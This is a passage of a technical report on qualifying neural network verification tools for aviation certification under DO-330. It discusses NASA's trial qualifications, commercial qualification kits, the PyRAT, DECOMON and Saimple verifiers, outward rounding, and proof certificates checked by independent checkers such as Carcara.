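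### Two trial qualifications

Formal tools had rarely been qualified when NASA, encouraged by the FAA, paid for two studies of whether qualifying them was feasible. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* dates the studies to 2014–2016. Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, led one with the University of Iowa, and Kestrel Technology led the other. Both teams simulated a qualification outside any real aircraft project.

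The Rockwell Collins team chose Kind 2, an open-source model checker, and published a full report, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017), and a chapter in *NASA Formal Methods* (Barrett, Davies and Kahsai, 2017). Kind 2 resembles a neural network verifier from the user's side. It takes a property and a program in Lustre, a language for control software, and either confirms that the property holds or returns a sequence of inputs that violates it. It depends on an external solver, Z3. The team used it to check the part of a flight guidance system that switches between modes such as holding a heading or an altitude. The claim covered only objectives that Kind 2 checked directly, so criterion 3 and TQL-5 applied.

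The team wrote 111 operational requirements covering the features of Lustre that the project used, the checks that Kind 2 must make on its input, and properties that it must correctly judge true or false. Tests can't cover a whole programming language, so the team restricted the requirements to a finite part of the grammar and limited the length of the inputs. The limits on layers and network size in the table above serve the same purpose.

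Some tests exposed errors in Kind 2. The developers had fixed some by the time the chapter appeared and planned to fix the rest. Unfixed errors would not have prevented qualification, because DO-330 lets an applicant use a tool with known errors after identifying their impact and limiting the tool's use accordingly. Certification experts at Rockwell Collins reviewed the package and concluded that it met DO-330. The team found no barriers to qualification and judged that TQL-5 required nothing especially difficult or costly for a model checker. They estimated that a package for a small proof checker that confirms Kind 2's results would take about 75% as much work as the Kind 2 package, but the chapter gives no absolute figure for either.

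The team also concluded that developers should give users a bug tracker. Formal tools contain complicated translations and optimisations, so users are likely to find defects and need the tracker to understand the tool's limits.

The study is good evidence that a company can assemble the package, but weaker evidence that an authority would accept one for a neural network verifier, because the reviewers worked for the company that led the study. It also excluded the tools that translated the flight guidance model into Lustre, and a runway project would face a similar question about the program that exports its network to ONNX. Tests may also miss bugs that appear only on networks with thousands of inputs, because testers can work out the right answer in advance only for small networks.

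Kestrel Technology worked with Honeywell Aerospace and Smart Information Flow Technologies on the model checker Java PathFinder and the static analysis engine CodeHawk. In *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling*, Bush, Oglesby and colleagues first assessed theoretical soundness issues that could affect qualifying three categories of formal tools. They then simulated the qualification of the two tools and investigated how to reduce the risk when a project chains such tools together. An applicant with a neural network verifier can start from the model checking and static analysis examples in the documents NASA published. Bound propagation is closer to CodeHawk's kind of static analysis than to model checking.

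### What TQL-4 adds

If the applicant wants to drop the noisy-image tests at level A or B, the verifier needs TQL-4. The chapter in Barrett and colleagues breaks down the objectives at each level:

| Area | TQL-5 | TQL-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the tool, including operational requirements | 6 | 7 |
| Planning the tool's development | 0 | 2 |
| Developing the tool | 0 | 5 |
| Verifying the tool's detailed requirements | 0 | 8 |
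| Verifying the tool's design | 0 | 1 |
| Testing the tool during development | 0 | 2 |
| Verifying those tests | 0 | 2 |
| Configuration management | 2 | 5 |
| Quality assurance | 2 | 2 |
| Liaison with the authority | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 38 |

Twenty of the 24 extra objectives concern how the developers planned, built and tested the tool, and three concern configuration management. The last requires someone to verify the operational requirements, which must be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent, according to FAS (2020).

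A university group can seldom supply the developers' records because it never created them. The Kind 2 team notes that many formal tools come from academic research and may lack written requirements, test cases, designs and architecture descriptions. A research group needs a working program and convincing experiments to publish a paper, so it has little reason to write a requirement for every function first. By the time a company asks for the records, the student who wrote the bounding engine may have left.

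DO-330 allows an applicant to fill gaps in the data for a commercial tool. To do this for a neural network verifier, the applicant would have to work out from the code what each function should do, write that down as requirements and test every one. Pothon explains that the requirements should also identify the ways the tool can fail and define how it responds, so that it doesn't produce wrong outputs. The applicant would be doing much of the developer's work after the fact, on code it didn't write.

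Pothon also describes how service history can support qualification. The applicant first qualifies the tool at TQL-5 and keeps the other tests. If records from several projects show that those tests never found an error, the applicant can propose dropping them and use the records to support TQL-4. Such records would be less persuasive for a neural network verifier. They might show that the noisy-image tests add little, but not that the verifier is correct, because random noise seldom produces the counterexamples that a faulty verifier misses.

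Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, DECOMON and Saimple, were developed with industrial use or certification in mind, and their developers may be better able to supply these records.

### What commercial kits contain

Makers of conventional tools sell much of the package ready-made, as a *qualification kit*. DO-330 makes this possible by letting the developer of a commercial tool write general operational requirements, which each user supplements for a particular project.

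MathWorks' *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)* contains qualification plans, operational requirements, test cases, test procedures and reports for verification tools in the company's Simulink and Polyspace product families. Engineers use Simulink to design control systems and Polyspace to analyse code. MathWorks warns that the kit does not "prequalify" anything. Customers must run the tests in their own environment and remain responsible for the result. MathWorks' *Tool Qualification* adds that the kit includes references on the soundness of formal techniques, and that customers license it separately from the tools and can use it on any number of projects.

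AbsInt sells support kits for Astrée and for its analysers of execution time and memory use. A separate product documents AbsInt's development process, including its plans for developing and verifying the tools. The factsheet for this product refers to the older DO-178B. University groups usually lack such development records. Lauterbach, which makes debugging equipment, offers a *Tool Qualification Support-Kit* for TQL-5, with templates and test cases that customers can adapt.

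In the car industry, TrustInSoft markets its C and C++ analyser as qualified under ISO 26262. It reports that the analyser found every defect in 1,008 test cases without a false alarm, and that the software company eSOL used it to support an ASIL D certification of an operating system. These are the vendor's own claims, and buyers would still have to classify the analyser for their own use.

None of these vendors advertises a kit for a neural network verifier. MathWorks comes closest, because it also sells Deep Learning Toolbox, whose verification library can check a network's robustness. MathWorks's description of its qualification kit doesn't mention this library, but it refers customers to the product documentation for the full list of supported tools, so an applicant would need to check there. *The Road to AI Certification*, a post by the toolbox's product manager, García, presents verification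 as an important part of certifying networks but doesn't mention a qualification kit. García wrote it when the industry still expected ED-324 in late 2024, so it may be out of date.

### Who would pay for a kit

Kits make sense when many customers need nearly the same package. Suppose, for illustration, that a TQL-5 package takes 100 days of work, and that a vendor could do 70 of those days once for everybody, leaving 30 for each customer. With one customer, the kit saves no work. Ten customers working separately would need 1,000 days, but with a kit the total would be 370 days, 70 for the vendor and 300 for the customers.

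Static analysers suit this model because almost every C program can divide by zero or run past the end of an array, so customers want to prove the same properties. Users of neural network verifiers have networks with different layers and want to prove different properties over different input regions, so a vendor could do less of the work in advance. There are also few customers while ED-324 remains a draft. Many of the leading verifiers are free research programs, so their developers have no licence income to pay for a kit. These developers gain more from releasing a faster version than from maintaining an old one, but each release could require changes to the qualification data.

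A company that needs a verifier now can realistically do the TQL-5 work itself, by adapting NASA's public documents and without the developers' cooperation. The Kind 2 team observes that most aerospace engineers are unfamiliar with soundness and most developers of formal tools are unfamiliar with certification, so finding the right people may be harder than paying for the work.

A vendor could save its customers far more work at TQL-4, where each customer would otherwise have to reconstruct the development records. But TQL-4 matters only at levels A and B, and EASA and the first issue of ED-324 both exclude neural networks from those levels. A vendor that prepared the records today would therefore have almost no buyers for them.

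## Verifiers engineered for certification

Qualifying a research verifier means working with decisions that its developers made with other goals in mind, and some of these are hard to undo. For example, if a program ignores rounding error, fixing it may mean changing every operation that computes a bound. Developers who plan for certification can account for rounding error from the start, avoid external solvers they can't inspect, and specify what each function should do before coding it.

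The written requirements would save the most work at TQL-4, but the design also matters at TQL-5. The runway project's arithmetic requirement, for instance, is much harder to meet with a verifier that doesn't control its rounding.

PyRAT, DECOMON and Saimple come closest to this idea. Their makers all have safety-critical products in mind, but differ widely in what they have published about the tools.

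### PyRAT and its zonotopes

CEA List, an institute of France's atomic energy commission, has developed PyRAT since 2019. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, describe it as closed source, with a free academic licence for research and teaching. A company would need its own agreement with CEA.

PyRAT uses *abstract interpretation*, which encloses all the values that the network can compute in a simple shape and carries that shape through the layers. The kind of shape is the *abstract domain*. The simplest is a box, which is the interval arithmetic from the two-neuron example. PyRAT's main domain is the *zonotope*, which writes each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables:

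value = β + α₁ε₁ + α₂ε₂ + …

Each noise symbol ε can take any value from −1 to 1, so the neuron's bounds are β plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the α's. Two neurons that depend on the same input share noise symbols, so the zonotope preserves the dependence between them, which intervals lose.

In the earlier two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], the input x is ε₁. A zonotope represents weighted sums exactly, but it cannot represent ReLU exactly when the input range crosses zero, because ReLU bends there. For a neuron whose input runs from a negative l to a positive u, PyRAT encloses the ReLU in a band with slope u/(u − l) and height −ul/(u − l), and adds a new noise symbol to cover the height. Here the slope and height are both ½.

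- The first neuron receives ε₁ and outputs ¼ + ½ε₁ + ¼ε₂.
- The second neuron receives −ε₁ and outputs ¼ − ½ε₁ + ¼ε₃.
- The sum is ½ + ¼ε₂ + ¼ε₃, with limits [0, 1].

The two ε₁ terms cancel. Intervals gave an upper limit of 2 and left the property "at most 1.5" undecided, but the zonotope proves it without a split.

The same cancellation helps with robustness, where the question is whether one class always scores higher than another. In an example from Lemesle and colleagues, one output is 3ε₀ + 2ε₁ − 2 and the other is ε₀ + 2ε₁. Their separate ranges, [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], overlap, so they don't show whether one output is always larger. The difference is 2ε₀ − 2, which is never above 0, so the first output never exceeds the second. PyRAT adds a layer to the end of the network to compute such differences.

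A zonotope still includes some impossible values. The formula for the first neuron goes down to −½, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. PyRAT can therefore add constraints, such as y ≥ 0 for a ReLU's output y. Finding the bounds is then an optimisation problem, which a verifier could send to an external solver. Lemesle and colleagues warn that such solvers are often unsound with respect to exact arithmetic, and they wrote their own method, which gives sound bounds for any choice of multiplier.

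For the first neuron, if y ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 0, then y ≥ y − λy = (1 − λ)y. PyRAT can minimize the right-hand side without the constraint y ≥ 0, using the simple formula for zonotopes. The resulting lower bound is −½ with λ = 0, −¼ with λ = ½, and 0, the true minimum, with λ = 1. All three bounds are correct. Stopping the search for the best λ too early leaves a loose bound, which may prevent PyRAT from proving a property that holds but can't lead to a false proof.

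PyRAT also offers *hybrid zonotopes*, which represent every ReLU exactly, but computing their bounds requires a MILP solver. The developers used Gurobi in their experiments.

### Outward rounding

Computers store a limited number of digits, so even a correct formula can give a wrong limit. For example, a computer that rounds to the nearest two decimal places would store 1/3 as 0.33. It would then compute an upper limit of 0.99 for the sum of three such values, although the true sum is 1. A verifier using this arithmetic would return a false "verified" for the claim that the sum stays below 0.995.

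*Outward rounding* prevents this by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. The computer stores each value as the interval [0.33, 0.34] and gets [0.99, 1.02] for the sum. Because this interval contains 1, the verdict is inconclusive. Real computers keep far more digits, so each error is tiny, but a large network needs millions of operations, and the errors can add up.

PyRAT can round outward at every operation, but only on a CPU, because it can't change how a GPU rounds. Users can also turn outward rounding off to save time. The same version of PyRAT can therefore return "verified" with or without outward rounding. For qualification, the Tool Operational Requirements would have to require that it stay on, and the tests would have to confirm that the tool refuses to run on a GPU.

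CEA's public statements have not always been this clear. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the PyRAT team claimed floating-point soundness only "when using CPU". Its 2025 entry claims floating-point soundness and fast GPU computation in the same paragraph, without explaining that a user can't have both at once.

Even with outward rounding, PyRAT's proof applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic. The aircraft's computer also rounds when it runs the network, so its outputs can differ slightly from the exact ones. To meet the runway project's arithmetic requirement, an applicant would still have to account for that difference, for instance by adding a safety margin to the property.

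### PyRAT's results

Lemesle and colleagues report the following results, with time limits of 60 seconds per property on LinearizeNN, 116 on ACAS Xu and 100 on CIFAR-100. The splitting columns give results for constrained zonotopes with branch and bound, which splits the inputs for the first three networks and the ReLUs for the last.

| Network | Inputs | Properties | Proved by plain zonotopes | Proved with splitting | Refuted with splitting | Undecided with splitting |
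|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mooring line monitor | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 60 | 3 | 58 | 2 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 4 | 138 | 47 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 100 | 0 | 32 | 12 | 56 |

The mooring line monitor comes from a real project at Technip Energies, an energy engineering company that wanted a network to detect the failure of the lines that hold an offshore platform in place. CEA's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed* (2022) reports that the company asked CEA List for help with the network's reliability. The network has three hidden layers of 25 neurons. The properties to be verified cover large regions of the input space, and PyRAT needed between 253 and 1,067 analyses per property when it split on ReLUs. Hybrid zonotopes proved all four properties in about 6 seconds, compared with about 95 seconds for ReLU splitting,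 but the Gurobi solver did most of the computation.

Airbus used PyRAT to check whether a version of ACAS Xu that stores its weights as 8-bit integers makes the same decisions as the lookup table it replaces. Where PyRAT proved that it does, Airbus's hybrid system could use the network. Integer arithmetic has no floating-point rounding error, so PyRAT had to account for this error only in the floating-point operations that remained. Airbus also presented an approach to certifying the hybrid system under ED-324. This is probably the closest any of these tools has come to a certification project, but Lemesle and colleagues do not report that an authority has approved the approach.

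Image networks are harder to verify. In the French research programme Confiance.ai, PyRAT proved robustness to small disturbances for more than 90% of a test set of 224 by 224 pixel images. The engineers had trained the networks to be easy to verify while still reaching 95% accuracy, and had adapted PyRAT to such large images, partly by using GPUs. The CIFAR-100 results in the table also came from a GPU. Outward rounding doesn't work on GPUs, so PyRAT's results on large images lack the protection that makes the tool attractive for certification.

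Outsiders have tested PyRAT in competition, where it finished third in 2023, second in 2024 and third in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues give its 2025 score as 1,228, behind α,β-CROWN with 1,567 and NeuralSAT with 1,430. They list PyRAT as running without a GPU, while both tools above it used one. This is good evidence that a verifier designed for careful arithmetic can compete with the fastest research tools, though the evidence would be stronger if the organisers had recorded whether outward rounding was on. PyRAT on a GPU needs a separate assessment, because neither the soundness claim nor this result covers it.

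The organisers found no incorrect PyRAT results when they applied the properties strictly. In a second count, they also accepted counterexamples that missed violating the property by up to one millionth, which made two of PyRAT's "verified" verdicts count as wrong. These two cases don't establish that PyRAT was unsound, because a near miss may not be a real violation. But α,β-CROWN, running on a GPU, had no incorrect results on either count, so the competition results don't show that outward rounding made PyRAT more reliable. Lemesle and colleagues also point out that PyRAT was one of only two tools assessed as correct on SoundnessBench, a benchmark proposed for the competition by the α,β-CROWN team rather than PyRAT's own developers.

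### DECOMON

Airbus develops DECOMON, a Python library for networks built with Keras. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists DECOMON under the MIT licence, which lets anyone read, change and reuse the code.

DECOMON computes two linear functions of the network's input for each neuron, one that never rises above the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, gives the general form for a neuron f_j:

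w̲ᵀx + b̲ ≤ f_j(x) ≤ w̄ᵀx + b̄.

The lines (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which settled the two-neuron example without a split, are upper bounds of this type.

*Introducing DECOMON*, a tutorial by Ducoffe (2025), explains that the library can compute such bounds forwards or backwards. A forward calculation carries them from the input to the output, while a backward calculation starts from the output and replaces each neuron with its bound until only the input remains. In the two-neuron network, the output is r₁ + r₂, where r₁ = ReLU(z₁) and r₂ = ReLU(z₂). The backward calculation replaces r₁ with (z₁ + 1)/2 and r₂ with (z₂ + 1)/2, then z₁ with x and z₂ with −x, which gives an upper limit of 1.

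To choose those lines, DECOMON needs the ranges of z₁ and z₂, which here are both [−1, 1]. Ducoffe calls the step that supplies these ranges an *oracle*. It can be a forward calculation, or further backward calculations on parts of the network. A mistake in the oracle makes everything after it unsafe. If it wrongly put z₁ in [−1, 0.5], the upper line would be (z₁ + 1)/3, which gives only 2/3 at z₁ = 1, where the ReLU outputs 1. Qualification tests would have to cover the oracle as well as the final limits.

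DECOMON accepts several shapes of input region besides boxes, which helps when sensor errors are related. It is incomplete on its own, meaning it cannot decide every case, and Ducoffe labels the undecided cases "maybe robust". Airbus also publishes AIROBAS, a library that combines DECOMON with adversarial attacks and other verification tools.

In the documentation for its *Decomon* library, Airbus says it hopes to promote formal certification of neural networks in safety-critical systems, but it makes no claim about floating-point soundness. The calculations run in TensorFlow or PyTorch. An applicant would have to estimate the rounding error separately or change the code, which the licence allows.

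Airbus has used these methods on *surrogates*, small networks that stand in for a slower reference model. Ducoffe (2022) describes one that estimates an aircraft's landing distance and must not predict a shorter distance than the reference model. Ducoffe (2024) later used DECOMON while training surrogates. The tool computed how far the outputs could move when the inputs changed slightly, and training penalised the network if they could move too far. For five problematic outputs, the fooling rate (how often an attack succeeds) was 5–10% lower than with earlier models.

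That result shows that DECOMON's bounds are useful for training, but it is weak evidence that they are always correct, because slightly wrong bounds could also have improved the network. DECOMON doesn't need to be qualified for this kind of training, provided the project verifies the finished network by other means. Ducoffe's tutorial also lists local stability for runway detection, which is close to the runway example, as a property of interest, but gives no results for it.

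DECOMON's public code and its history give an applicant some material to start from. For example, the release notes on Ecosyste.ms show that the developers added automatic type checks. Qualification also needs a fixed version, but the installation instructions in the April 2025 tutorial use a development branch named "refactor".

### Saimple

Saimple is a commercial product from Numalis, a French company founded in 2015 that has 23 employees. Customers can use it online or install it on their own computers. Numalis' *Saimple, Static Analyzer for AI Validation* describes the method as abstract interpretation that follows ISO/IEC 24029, a series of standards for assessing the robustness of neural networks.

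Numalis illustrates the method with an image of a runway. A shape encloses every disturbed version of the image, the tool passes this shape through the network, and the label is guaranteed if the resulting shape lies entirely on the "runway" side of the decision boundary. PyRAT works on the same principle. In these descriptions, Numalis doesn't name Saimple's abstract domains or make a claim about rounding. An applicant would have to ask the company for both to make the soundness argument that DO-333 requires.

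Saimple produces reports, and Numalis' *Neural network validation* says that users can trace every validation step. An assessor would find this useful, but the reports are evidence about the customer's network, and tool qualification needs evidence about Saimple itself. If a bug caused Saimple to return a false "verified", the report would record it along with the correct verdicts.

Numalis also expected Saimple to be the first tool to implement part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, which covers formal methods. The company knows the standard well as a major contributor to the series, but the claim that Saimple conforms comes from Numalis itself. The standard is for assessing networks and doesn't replace DO-330.

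Numalis lists projects on self-driving trains, space exploration and defence, but gives no results for them. The most relevant to certification is MLEAP, an EASA research project on approving machine learning in aviation. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists its use cases as transcribing air traffic control speech, avoiding collisions between drones with ACAS Xu, and inspecting aircraft with cameras. Numalis' *MLEAP project* says the company was responsible for the work on robustness. Numalis therefore has experience working with the regulator, but its part in MLEAP can't count as an independent check of its own tool.

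### How much the design is worth

The three makers' descriptions of their tools include no Tool Operational Requirements or qualification tests, so an applicant at TQL-5 would have to write both, as with any research verifier. The intention to build for certification is also sometimes weaker than it appears. CEA, for example, says it developed PyRAT because existing tools were difficult to connect to its networks and because it wanted to make verification easier to integrate.

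PyRAT has also gained features that would make TQL-4 qualification a lot of work. Its developers would need detailed requirements for at least seven abstract domains, two kinds of splitting, two numerical libraries and an optional GPU mode. The paper lists only three current main contributors, who would have to keep those requirements up to date.

PyRAT is closed source, which makes outside scrutiny harder. A researcher can give it a network whose true maximum is known exactly, set the limit slightly below that maximum and see whether the tool wrongly returns "verified". Such tests can expose a rounding bug, but they can't show that every operation rounds outward, which a reviewer could check by reading the code. Anyone can read DECOMON's code, but Airbus makes no claim about rounding to check.

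CEA and Numalis could supply qualification evidence for their tools, as MathWorks does for Polyspace, or let an assessor inspect the code in confidence.

An applicant who wanted to use PyRAT today could limit the task by allowing only one configuration: constrained zonotopes, input splitting and outward rounding, without the GPU or Gurobi. Constrained zonotopes with input splitting settled 185 of the 186 ACAS Xu properties, so the method suits networks that take a handful of sensor readings. On CIFAR-100 it proved only 8 of 100 properties, no more than constrained zonotopes did without splitting. The runway network has 4,096 inputs, more than the CIFAR-100 network, so its engineers would probably need the GPU mode and another solution to the rounding problem.

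## Checking a proof certificate instead of trusting the verifier

A project can also leave rounding errors in the verifier and catch their effects afterwards. The verifier runs on any suitable hardware and writes a proof certificate with each "verified" verdict. A separate program, the proof checker, then checks the certificate in exact arithmetic, and the project uses the verdict only if the checker accepts the certificate. If a rounding error or a bug in the verifier makes a certificate invalid, the checker rejects it, and the project has an inconclusive result instead of a false proof.

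### Why a checker is easier to trust

The main argument for this approach is that a checker is smaller than a verifier. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, say verification tools have more than 20,000 lines of code. Much of that code chooses the next neuron to split, tightens bounds or divides work among processors. A checker needs none of it, because the certificate already records the splits and bounds that led to the proof. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a mature verifier as a complex library for several platforms, and calls proving it correct directly "close to infeasible". A checker is small enough to prove correct, and one group has done so.

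Checking certificates also lets a company change the verifier freely. A company that qualifies a verifier has to fix the version of every program the verifier depends on, and review the qualification evidence whenever one of them changes. With certificates, its engineers could install a faster release every month, because they rely only on the checker, which stays the same. They could also archive the certificates so that an assessor could check them years later with a different checker.

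Qualifying a small checker instead of the verifier may save less work on the first qualification than the difference in code size suggests. The Kind 2 team estimated that a TQL-5 package for a small checker would take about 75% as much work as one for the model checker. The reduction should be larger at TQL-4, where somebody must write and test detailed requirements for every function in the tool. These estimates assume that an authority accepts a qualified checker in place of a qualified verifier.

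### How multipliers prove that a case is impossible

Take the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1] again, with the property that the output is at most 1.5. Write z₁ and z₂ for the inputs to the two ReLUs, r₁ and r₂ for their outputs, and y for the network's output. The network then gives three linear equations:

- E1: x − z₁ = 0
- E2: −x − z₂ = 0
- E3: r₁ + r₂ − y = 0

A counterexample would satisfy these equations and both ReLUs, with x between −1 and 1 and y at least 1.5.

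We can multiply each equation by some number and add the results. Any solution must make this sum 0, because it makes the terms of each equation add up to 0. If the limits on the variables make the sum always negative, there is no solution. The multipliers are therefore a complete proof, and anyone can check it with a little arithmetic.

In general, the equations are Av = 0, where v contains all the variables, with lower limits l and upper limits u. Let w be the list of multipliers and let c = wᵀA be the coefficients of the sum. Then w proves that no solution exists if

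Σ cⱼuⱼ (over positive cⱼ) + Σ cⱼlⱼ (over negative cⱼ) < 0.

The left-hand side is the largest value the sum can take. *Farkas' lemma* guarantees that if the equations and limits have no solution, a suitable w exists, so the verifier can always find one. If w passes the test, it is a valid proof, even if the verifier made arithmetic errors while computing it.

Farkas' lemma covers only linear constraints, and a ReLU is linear only once we know whether its input is positive or negative. The certificate is therefore a tree in which each split on a ReLU creates two branches and each leaf has its own multipliers.

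### The certificate for the two-neuron network

Here the verifier needs to split only the first neuron. The table gives the full certificate.

| Place in the tree | Facts added by the split | Multipliers | What they prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root, lemma | None | 1 × E2 | z₂ = −x ≤ 1, so r₂ ≤ 1 |
| First leaf (neuron 1 inactive) | z₁ ≤ 0 and r₁ = 0 | 1 × E3 | r₁ + r₂ − y ≤ 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Second leaf (neuron 1 active), lemma | z₁ ≥ 0 and E4: z₁ − r₁ = 0 | 1 × E1 + 1 × E2 | z₂ = −z₁ ≤ 0, so r₂ ≤ 0 |
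| Second leaf, contradiction | As above | 1 × E1 + 1 × E3 + 1 × E4 | x + r₂ − y ≤ 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

In the second leaf, adding E1, E3 and E4 cancels z₁ and r₁ and leaves x + r₂ − y, which must equal 0 but is at most −0.5. In the first leaf, E3 alone gives a contradiction of the same size. Both leaves are impossible, so no counterexample exists.

The two *lemmas* record tighter bounds that the verifier found while running. Multipliers prove the first half of each lemma, such as z₂ ≤ 0. The second half, in this case r₂ ≤ 0, follows from the shape of the ReLU, not the equations. The certificate therefore names the rule it uses, which the checker looks up in a fixed list. Without the lemma in the second leaf, the verifier would have had to split the second neuron too.

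### The checker's walk through the tree

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how the checker works. It first confirms that the equations, limits and ReLUs at the root of the proof tree match the original problem. It then visits every node, following each branch to the end before starting the next. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the two cases of a ReLU in the problem and adds the new facts to its list. It checks each lemma before using the bound. At a leaf, it computes the sum from the multipliers and confirms that its largest possible value is negative. None of these steps involves division, which makes the arithmetic more stable.

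Checking the certificate would catch the earlier bug, in which the verifier missed the part of [−1, 0.5] where x < 0 and wrongly confirmed that the output is at most 0.8. The certificate would contain only the active case of the first neuron, so the checker would reject it at the first split for lacking the inactive case. A made-up leaf for that case would also fail, because x = −1 violates the property there and no multipliers can prove a contradiction among equations that have a solution.

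The checker can't detect a mistake that happened before the problem reached it, such as a misread weight in the ONNX file.

### Marabou's certificates for ACAS Xu

Isac, Barrett and colleagues modified Marabou to produce proof certificates, making it, as far as they knew, the first neural network verifier to do so. The main difficulty was that Marabou can tighten bounds thousands of times in a single run. Many of those bounds play no part in the final contradiction, so storing a proof for each one would waste memory. The modified Marabou instead keeps two lists of multipliers per variable, one justifying its current lower bound and the other its current upper bound, and replaces a list when the corresponding bound improves. Each list refers directly to the original equations and bounds at the current search node, so the intermediate steps can be discarded.

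The team tested this on 180 problems, checking four properties on each of 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned "verified" on 113. The certificates had over 1.46 million leaves and averaged about 13,000 each. Producing them added an average of 5.7% to the running time, and checking a certificate was usually considerably faster than solving the problem. The true overhead is probably higher than 5.7%, because the team turned off the bounding methods that couldn't yet produce certificates.

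The checker rejected 77 leaves across 16 problems, most of which had only a few rejections. The other 97 problems passed completely. The team then gave each rejected leaf to cvc5, an SMT solver (a general-purpose program for deciding logical formulas that involve arithmetic). It proved every one impossible in under 20 seconds. All the verdicts were therefore right, and only the multipliers were wrong, probably because of rounding.

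A certification project could treat rejected leaves the same way, but it would then also rely on cvc5. Isac and colleagues suggest having the SMT solver produce its own proof of the leaf to replace the faulty proof in the tree.

### Exact arithmetic and a checker with its own proof

Marabou's first checker didn't fully solve the problem it was built for. Cordeiro and colleagues note that it is a C++ program inside Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic. In double precision, 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 evaluates to about −3 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. A leaf whose sum can reach 0 contains no contradiction, but a checker that only tested whether the computed value was negative would accept it. The checker is much smaller than the verifier, but a cautious assessor would still ask, as with the verifier, whether the code is correct and whether rounding can make its result wrong.

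In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. Imandra calculates with unlimited precision, so the checker doesn't round. It also lets them prove theorems about the checker's code in the same system. The main theorem concerns a leaf: for any multipliers, equations and limits, if the checker accepts the multipliers, no values within the limits satisfy the equations. A second theorem has to show that every lemma the checker accepts is an instance of a permitted rule.

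In 2023 the team had stated what it wanted to prove but had proved only supporting facts from linear algebra. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof but left some of it for future work. By 2025 the group reported a full proof of certificate correctness. That proof doesn't cover the OCaml compiler, the library for exact arithmetic or the tool that translates Imandra code into OCaml, so a project would still have to trust all three.

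The exact checker is slow. In the 2023 experiment it took about 150 times as long as the C++ version on the same ACAS Xu certificates, though never more than 40 minutes. Part of the slowdown comes from storing the multipliers as plain lists. This was the slower of two options, but the proofs focused on it because lists are easier to reason about.

For a certification project, 40 minutes is tolerable. The runway project has 1,000 problems, which at 40 minutes each would take 28 days on one processor or about a day on 28 processors. But the runway network may have up to 50,000 neurons, while an ACAS Xu network has 300.

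### A standard format and an independent checker

Each early checker read only one verifier's certificates. The Imandra checker, for instance, reads Marabou's own format, stored as a JSON file. With a common format, several checkers could be used on the same certificate, and one qualified checker could check certificates from several verifiers.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier built on Marabou that writes its certificates in Alethe, a format that SMT solvers already use, so an existing program, Carcara, can check them. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it uses exact arithmetic, has much less code than PICID, and comes from a different group. For a stricter check, a project could use other tools that translate Alethe proofs into the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, or some of Alethe's rules into Rocq, another theorem prover.

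PICID also uses the certificates to speed up its search. When it finds a contradiction, it identifies the splits that the multipliers depended on. If a leaf lies below twenty splits but its contradiction depends on only three, the same contradiction will hold wherever those three recur, so PICID can skip those branches. On problems where the property was verified, PICID ran 2.3 to 5 times as fast on average as a version of Marabou that writes the same kind of certificate. Splitting the work across 16 processor cores made it faster still.

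The table shows the results with 16 cores. Carcara used a single core, with up to 64 GB of memory.

| Benchmark | Neurons | "Verified" verdicts | Certificate accepted in full | Certificate incomplete or rejected | Checker ran out of time or memory | No certificate | Average time to verify | Average time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 110 | 98 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 618 s | 1,014 s |
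| CERSYVE | 64–198 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 158 s | 71 s |
| SAFENLP | 128 | 263 | 216 | 0 | 1 | 46 | 124 s | 244 s |
| MNIST_FC | 512–1,024 | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 520 s | 263 s |

Isac and colleagues say that more than 99% of the certificates were valid. That figure excludes the 12 certificates that Carcara couldn't finish checking and the 54 verdicts that had no certificate. A project that accepted only fully checked verdicts would have kept 527 of the 598 verdicts, or 88%.

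The 54 verdicts without a certificate came from Marabou's preprocessing, for which PICID can't yet produce proofs. The missing proofs also affect the other verdicts, because their certificates start from the problem as simplified by preprocessing. If preprocessing removed a constraint by mistake or merged two variables that aren't equal, Carcara could accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. A project would have to turn preprocessing off, check it separately or wait for PICID's developers to add proofs for it, which they plan to do.

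The CERSYVE results are the best evidence that the method works. On one problem, probably because of rounding, PICID returned "verified" although a counterexample exists. However, its certificate was incomplete. PICID tests the multipliers before writing a leaf and marks the leaf as an unproven gap if they fail. The gaps here covered the cases where the mistake could have happened. A project that accepted only complete certificates would have avoided the false verdict without needing a second verifier to find the counterexample. Carcara rejected two other certificates from the same benchmark outright.

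### Faster verifiers and larger networks

The largest networks in PICID's results have 1,024 neurons, and it supports only ReLU activations. Its developers say that other piecewise linear functions would be easy to add. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid are harder, because no finite number of splits makes them linear. The equations can represent the runway network's convolutional layers, because a convolutional layer is a weighted sum. However, the network could be about 50 times as large as any in PICID's results.

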